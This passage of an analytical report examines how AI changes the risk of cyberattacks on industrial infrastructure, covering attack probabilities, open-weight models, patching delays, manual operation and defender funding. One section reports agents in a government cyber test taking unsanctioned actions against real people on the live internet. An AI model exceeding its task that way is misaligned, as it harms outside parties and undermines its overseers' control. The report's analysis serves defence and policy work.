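Disrupting one site often has little effect on the wider public. Sabin cites a report in *The Telegraph* that Iran-backed hackers broke into a British power plant in the summer of 2026 and caused a four-day shutdown. The shutdown didn't affect Britain's wider electricity supply.

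AI can reduce the work of attacking each site, which makes it easier to attack many, as it did in the 2025 espionage campaign. But attackers can also reach many sites without AI if the equipment is similar enough, as probably happened in the July water attacks. AI might help more where attackers have to study each site separately.

GovAI considers coordination across sites the main constraint on causing a catastrophic blackout, but AI's ability to coordinate such an attack remains untested. Each extra site gives defenders another chance to notice the attack and warn the other sites.

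### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an attack has five stages, each with an independent 50% chance of success. The chance of completing the attack is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If AI raises the chance of success at three of the stages to 90%, the chance of completing the attack rises to 0.9³ × 0.5², or about 18%.

Now suppose the last stage is getting past an independent safety system, with a 1% chance of success. With the same help from AI at three of the four earlier stages, the whole attack's chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.01, which is less than 0.4%. Even if AI made the first four stages certain to succeed, that chance would be only 1%.

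AI makes success almost six times as likely in both cases. Attacks on 1,000 utilities without the strong last stage would succeed about 180 times instead of about 30, but attacks on ten plants with the strong last stage would most likely still all fail. AI therefore matters most when there are many weak targets, especially if it also makes each attempt cheaper. The small increase in the chance of success at the well-protected plants could still matter if one success there would kill many people.

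The calculation depends heavily on the stages being independent, which they rarely are. A utility that neglects its passwords may also neglect its firewalls and alarms. Suppose each stage succeeds 90% of the time at the half of utilities that are badly run, and 10% of the time at the half that are well run. Each stage still succeeds 50% of the time on average, but about 30% of attacks would get through every stage, instead of 3%.

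Dependence between stages can also help the defender. If an intruder sets off an alarm early, staff may disconnect the plant, which makes every later stage harder. The 1% for the safety system also holds only if the intruder's earlier successes don't help against it. They might help if the safety system shares a network or an engineering workstation with the ordinary controls.

### Was expertise the main barrier?

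Some specialists think most attackers stayed away from industrial systems because they lacked expertise, and that AI is quickly removing this barrier. Brian Proctor told Greig that "the barrier that used to be expertise is now time". Samuel Linares of Accenture told Alspach that AI models could guide someone who knows nothing about OT into "doing very dangerous things". Harry Thomas of Frenos argued that industrial operators can no longer rely on their equipment's obscurity for protection.

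Others think access, knowledge of the physical process and motive still matter more. Dragos found no new ways to attack industrial systems in the Monterrey attack, only faster use of familiar techniques. Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace told Sabin that AI gives attackers "more speed and reach", but that exposed equipment and systems that are hard to patch were problems long before AI. People on both sides work for companies that sell security products or advice, so commercial interest doesn't explain the disagreement.

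Each side has a point about a different kind of attack. Expertise was never much of a barrier to the crudest attacks. Activists had already overflowed water tanks in Texas, and many more people could have done so if they had wanted to. Expertise matters a great deal for causing an explosion at a refinery, but an attacker would also have to get past the safety systems.

AI's effect on expertise probably matters most for attacks between these extremes, such as the one that stopped the heating in Lviv. Those attackers had to understand particular controllers but didn't have to defeat a safety system. Investigators have linked most attacks of this kind to states. If criminals or activists began using AI to carry them out regularly, that would be strong evidence that a lack of expertise had previously stopped them.

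The number of attacks is a less reliable guide. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* reports that Waterfall Security Solutions, an industrial security company, counted 57 cyberattacks with physical impact worldwide in 2025. That number could rise because more people have the skills to attack, or because a war gives more skilled people a reason to.

### Who can use the most capable models?

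A developer that runs a model on its own servers can block suspicious use, close an attacker's account and train the model to refuse harmful requests. These safeguards are imperfect, as the intrusions in Mexico and elsewhere show, but they add work and risk for the attacker.

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and its developer can't withdraw the copies. In an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it received, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. AISI says open-weight models pose "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" but also recognises benefits such as privacy and lower cost, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

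The best open-weight models are currently several months behind the best closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open models performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months in October 2026. If it stays about the same, an open-weight model could match GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities in the first half of 2027.

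Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, a model attackers can already use, turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. The owner of an industrial system who takes months to install a fix would give attackers even more time to do something similar.

The gap between open-weight and closed models may be larger for work on industrial processes than for ordinary hacking. In PLCBench, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro produced the full physical effect in 5 of 48 runs, while OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.5 did so in 38 of 48. One benchmark can't show that open-weight models lag in general, but it suggests that one that matches a closed model at breaking into computers could still be worse at controlling industrial equipment such as a tank.

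Safeguards and delays most affect criminals and activists who can't develop strong models themselves. A well-funded state may have its own models and can employ people who already understand industrial equipment.

### AI acting without instruction

An AI agent that attacked a plant without being told to would need the capability, harmful tendencies and access that Bengio and colleagues describe. It would also need a goal that the attack served and enough computing power to finish the attack. The people responsible for the agent would have to fail to notice the attack or fail to stop it.

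In July 2026, during a cyber test at AISI, agents in 10 of 122 runs took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the most serious attempts failed, and investigators found no resulting real-world harm.

The incident is good evidence that some current models tend to exceed their instructions, because nobody had told the agents to target real people. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic later called the behaviour of its Mythos 5 model, which took most of the actions, severe.

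AISI's test is much weaker evidence that an AI would attack infrastructure on its own initiative. AISI had given the agents a hacking task, allowed them to use the internet and switched off the developers' misuse filters. The agents were still trying to complete that task, and AISI couldn't be certain when they understood that their actions were real. They didn't break out of the test environment, and the report doesn't mention any industrial equipment. The rate of ten runs out of 122 (about 8%) can't be used to estimate how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

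People can control access more directly than an attack's other requirements. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran before resuming most of its evaluations.

A plant owner who installs an AI agent to help run equipment has a similar choice about what to let it do. An agent that can only read sensor data and advise an operator would still have to gain control of the equipment to attack it, whereas one allowed to change set points would already have that control.

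## Can operators repair and recover fast enough?

A plant owner can limit what an AI agent may control, but cannot control when someone publishes a flaw in the plant's equipment. An attacker with a capable model may then need only hours to turn that flaw into a working attack, while the owner may need months to repair it. Until then, the owner has to rely on other barriers and on being able to run the process without its computers.

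### Why repairs take so long

According to NIST's guide to OT security, industrial equipment typically lasts 10 to 15 years, while office computers last three to five. Some controllers run for decades, and the manufacturer may have stopped updating them by then. Even when an update exists, operators often can't take the system offline to install it, so known flaws can go unfixed for years, as The Next Web's *Anthropic signs CrowdStrike, Hitachi and 9 more to defend power and water* (2026) explains.

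Some repairs have to wait for a planned shutdown. A nuclear reactor usually stops to refuel every 18 to 24 months, and a refinery may run for several years between major maintenance shutdowns. If a flaw became public at a random point in the reactor's cycle, the owner would wait nine to twelve months on average for the next stop. Engineers also have to recheck that an updated safety controller will stop the process when it should. Updates to aircraft and some medical devices may also need a regulator's approval.

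Installing an update can stop a plant. In March 2008, an engineer updated a computer on the business network of the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia. The computer exchanged data with the plant's control system, and restarting it reset some of the control system's data. The safety systems treated the missing readings as a drop in cooling water and shut the reactor down for two days.

Even looking for flaws can be risky. In 2005, researchers at Sandia National Laboratories described how a scan that only checked which devices were on a network made a nine-foot robotic arm swing around. Another scan froze a system at a chip factory and ruined $50,000 worth of silicon wafers. Newer equipment tolerates scanning better, but much of the equipment that most needs checking is old.

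### How large is the gap?

Good public figures for how long industrial flaws stay unrepaired are scarce. One of the few for safety-critical equipment, the average of 491 days for critical updates in hospitals, comes from a company developing tools to shorten the delay. For the US power grid, NERC's standards require owners of high- and medium-impact systems to check for new security patches at least every 35 days. Owners then have another 35 days to install each relevant patch or write a plan to reduce the risk another way. An owner could therefore comply and still leave a flaw unpatched for 70 days, or much longer with a plan.

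Attackers can work much faster. In POWER Magazine's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026), the equipment maker Siemens Energy says AI needs 15 minutes to exploit a vulnerability. In August 2025, the researchers Efi Weiss and Nahman Khayet similarly reported that their AI system could write working exploits for published flaws in 10 to 15 minutes, for about a dollar each. They tested it on open-source software, whose code anyone can read, but industrial controllers usually run closed software on specialised hardware. Forescout's researchers needed hours and hundreds of dollars to adapt an exploit from one controller to another.

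Releasing a repair can also help attackers, as the exploits built from Firefox's security fixes showed. Experts told Alspach that attackers can use AI to study industrial vendors' updates in the same way.

Even at the slower pace, an attacker could have a working exploit weeks before the grid rules require an owner to do anything. Faster patching alone can't close that gap. But an exploit is useless to an attacker who can't reach the controller, and an owner can usually take a device off the internet or tighten a firewall in much less than 70 days. Many victims of the July 2026 water attacks didn't need a patch, because their main weakness was an unchanged default login.

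### Running a plant without its controllers

When an attacker disables a controller, the consequences depend on what still works without it. An independent shutdown system can stop a dangerous process, but somebody has to restart it. Service returns sooner if staff can run the equipment by hand, or if they have a clean copy of the controller's program to reload, as they did at the smaller Polish heat plant. If the attackers have ruined the device itself, the owner needs a spare. In Ukraine in 2015, the attackers overwrote the internal software of communication devices at the substations, and the companies had to replace the devices.

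Manual operation needs valves and breakers that people can work by hand, gauges that work without the control network, and enough staff who know what to do. After a ransomware attack in March 2019, the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro went back to manual and paper methods at many of its plants. Some retired workers returned to help because they remembered the old methods. The company kept producing, but recovery took weeks and cost tens of millions of dollars.

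In a 2026 SANS Institute survey of 696 industrial security practitioners, only 15% said they could keep their critical processes producing safely by hand for more than 48 hours (Mirko Zorz, 2026, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*). Another 34% said they were partially capable, and 40% didn't know.

Some of the other 85% may also be able to keep running. About half of the respondents thought their plants were at least partially capable of manual operation, and many of the 40% who didn't know may work at plants that could manage it. Their uncertainty is still a problem, because a crew that has never tried running the plant by hand would have to learn during an attack.

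Hinton (2026) notes in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* that the survey had seven vendor sponsors, several of which sell tools for monitoring industrial networks. The respondents were also judging their own plants. People who answer a SANS survey probably pay more attention to security than average, so the results may be worse at small utilities.

Other survey figures need similar care. In SANS' 2026 survey, 34% of respondents reported an incident in their control systems in the past year. TechRepublic's *Industrial Systems Under Siege* describes a Siemens Energy survey in which 77% reported a security compromise that had exposed confidential information or disrupted industrial operations. The second question is broader, but the difference shows how much such figures depend on the wording and on who answers. In 2023, SANS found that 56% of organisations had a documented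 and practised plan for running in a reduced or manual capacity. A plan for getting through a few hours could have counted, so the figure doesn't show that readiness has since collapsed.

Security executives were much more confident than the practitioners. In a separate SANS survey, every executive who answered expected production to continue if attackers completely compromised the company's office systems. 38% expected it to continue indefinitely on isolated control systems, and 62% expected to keep it going by hand for a time. Losing the office network is less serious than losing the controls, so the two groups' answers don't directly contradict each other. But only 58% of the executives' exercise programmes require plant managers and frontline operators to take part, even though they would have to run the process.

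Even 48 hours of manual operation may not be enough to cover an outage. Hinton reports that 31% of the ransomware incidents in the 2026 survey kept a facility or system down for eight to 30 days, and another 11% for one to three months. SANS Institute (2025) reported that almost one incident in five took more than a month to repair fully. In the 2026 survey, 27% of respondents estimated that they could restore their most critical facility in a day or less.

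Recovery often depends on very few people. In the 2026 survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two key employees would delay their response or put it at severe risk. Many also depend on their suppliers, and 58% expected to shut down or be unable to operate within a year if their main automation vendor disappeared. A campaign against many plants at once would strain the same vendors, because every victim would need engineers and spare parts at the same time.

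### What AI can do for defenders

After an attack on one utility, others usually receive a written description of it. To find out whether their own defences would have stopped it, they need someone to rebuild the attack, which can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars, according to *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL). PNNL's work with Claude on a model water plant relied on an agent called ALOHA, which rebuilds an attack from a defender's description and runs it against the target in an isolated environment. The defenders then improve their protections and have ALOHA try again.

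The attack on the model water plant had more than 100 steps. Anthropic reports that when one of the researchers' prepared tools failed, Claude noticed and used a different known technique. PNNL describes its three hours of work with Claude as defending against the attack, while Anthropic describes the work as reconstructing it. Anthropic's more cautious description is probably more accurate, because reconstructing an attack can show defenders where they are weak but doesn't repair anything.

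AI could also make it affordable to protect rare equipment. Victor Wieczorek told Alspach that it is hard to develop security products for a system with perhaps only 12 copies in the world, even if a town depends on one of them. He expects AI agents to make tailored protection for such systems practical.

AI companies began offering their models to utilities on a large scale in late 2026. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion, with priority for water systems, grid operators, local governments and other organisations with few security resources. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) reports that the money is credit for OpenAI's own products, which it wants defenders to use within six months. OpenAI had already offered up to $1 million in credits and help to the states and utilities affected by that summer's attacks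 on water systems. OpenAI says the state and utility teams developed patches and confirmed the fixes while the water kept flowing.

In October, Anthropic announced a programme that gives 11 companies access to its models, engineers and threat research. The companies, which include Dragos and Rockwell Automation, already serve infrastructure operators. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that partners in an earlier project had used its models to find many vulnerabilities but had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. *Anthropic's new plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) reports that it is unclear how the partners will test and install fixes without disrupting utilities' operations.

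That difficulty limits how much AI can help older plants. If a model finds ten times as many flaws but the next shutdown is a year away, the owner must wait to fix most of them, and attackers with similar models may find some of them too. AI is more useful for work that doesn't require a shutdown, such as reviewing firewall rules, analysing suspicious activity or deciding which flaws matter most. Anthropic itself says that critical infrastructure "is hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix".

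There is little measured evidence that AI has made real plants safer. Booz Allen reported that attackers' success fell by more than 95% in tests of its own measures. OpenAI announced that about 2,000 organisations have access to its security models, but that figure doesn't measure how many attacks the models have stopped.

### Who lacks the staff and money?

Infrastructure organisations have long lacked the budget, staff and time to improve their defences, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). Geller says rural water utilities are among the worst off and usually have no security experts. Free credit for an AI model won't help a town much if its two water operators have no time to check what the model finds. The Water Watch Center, which works in 26 states, instead pays security companies to watch for intruders on the utilities'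 behalf.

Greig (2026) reports in *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity* that Accenture, Dragos and SANS Institute will provide tools, installation and training to up to 500 utilities. Any American water, electricity or gas utility with less than $100 million in annual revenue can apply, which the companies say covers 97% of them. If 500 utilities take part, the $10 million budget works out at about $20,000 each. The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems.

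The US government is also testing security and AI tools on water systems in Texas. Sabin (2026) reports in *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems* that the trial will last six months and may lead to a national programme. Until then, most small utilities will have to depend on their own budgets or on charity.

### New rules and who would pay for them

The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* (2026) argues that keeping essential services running through an attack should be a central aim of American AI security policy. The coalition held four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and made 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration on basic security, AI defences for industrial systems, and resilience during disruption. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security*, reports that the coalition also wants more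 secure product designs, protection for equipment that nobody can patch, and better funding for operators with few resources.

The coalition's founding members include Claroty and Nozomi Networks, which would benefit from more spending on industrial security. John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, told The IT Nerd that the advice was excellent but that organisations had needed it 15 or 20 years ago. He said some old systems are hard to replace, and owners can't even isolate some of them without causing serious operational problems. If a plant can't replace or isolate its old systems, a spare controller and a well-practised manual procedure may help it more than a rule it can't follow.

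In October, the coalition had also asked CISA to set mandatory security standards for the OT that federal agencies own, according to *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026). Such standards could protect government laboratories and hospitals, but they wouldn't apply to a town's waterworks.

Attempts to impose security rules on water utilities have met resistance over cost. The states and water associations that defeated the EPA's 2023 inspection requirement argued that the agency had exceeded its authority and that small systems and their customers would bear heavy costs. The cost objection has some merit because many security expenses are no lower for a small utility than for a large one. To raise $20,000 a year, a utility with 500 customers would have to charge each one $40, while a utility with 100,000 customers would have to charge each one 20 cents.

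A bill that Representative Rick Crawford reintroduced in April 2025 is meant to address some of these objections. It would create an industry-led body, under EPA oversight, to write and enforce security requirements for water systems, much as NERC does for the grid. The American Water Works Association, which had opposed the EPA's approach, supports the bill. It would exempt systems that serve fewer than 3,300 people, which make up most water systems but serve only a small share of customers. A separate bill would fund travelling specialists to help rural systems with cybersecurity.

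*The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, 2026) also distinguishes between utilities by size, calling for stronger defences for large ones, hands-on help for small ones, and federal support for both. This makes sense because a small utility may be unable to comply with a new rule unless somebody else does the work.

Zeljka Zorz reports that Britain's NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results in December 2026 by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments. An older assessment may assume that only a skilled team could take over a well-protected office network, and that staff would have weeks to notice. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15 hours to take over a simulated network that nobody was defending. An industrial company that follows NCSC's advice would have to consider whether it could cut the link between office and plant in the middle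 of the night, and how long its staff could then keep the process running.
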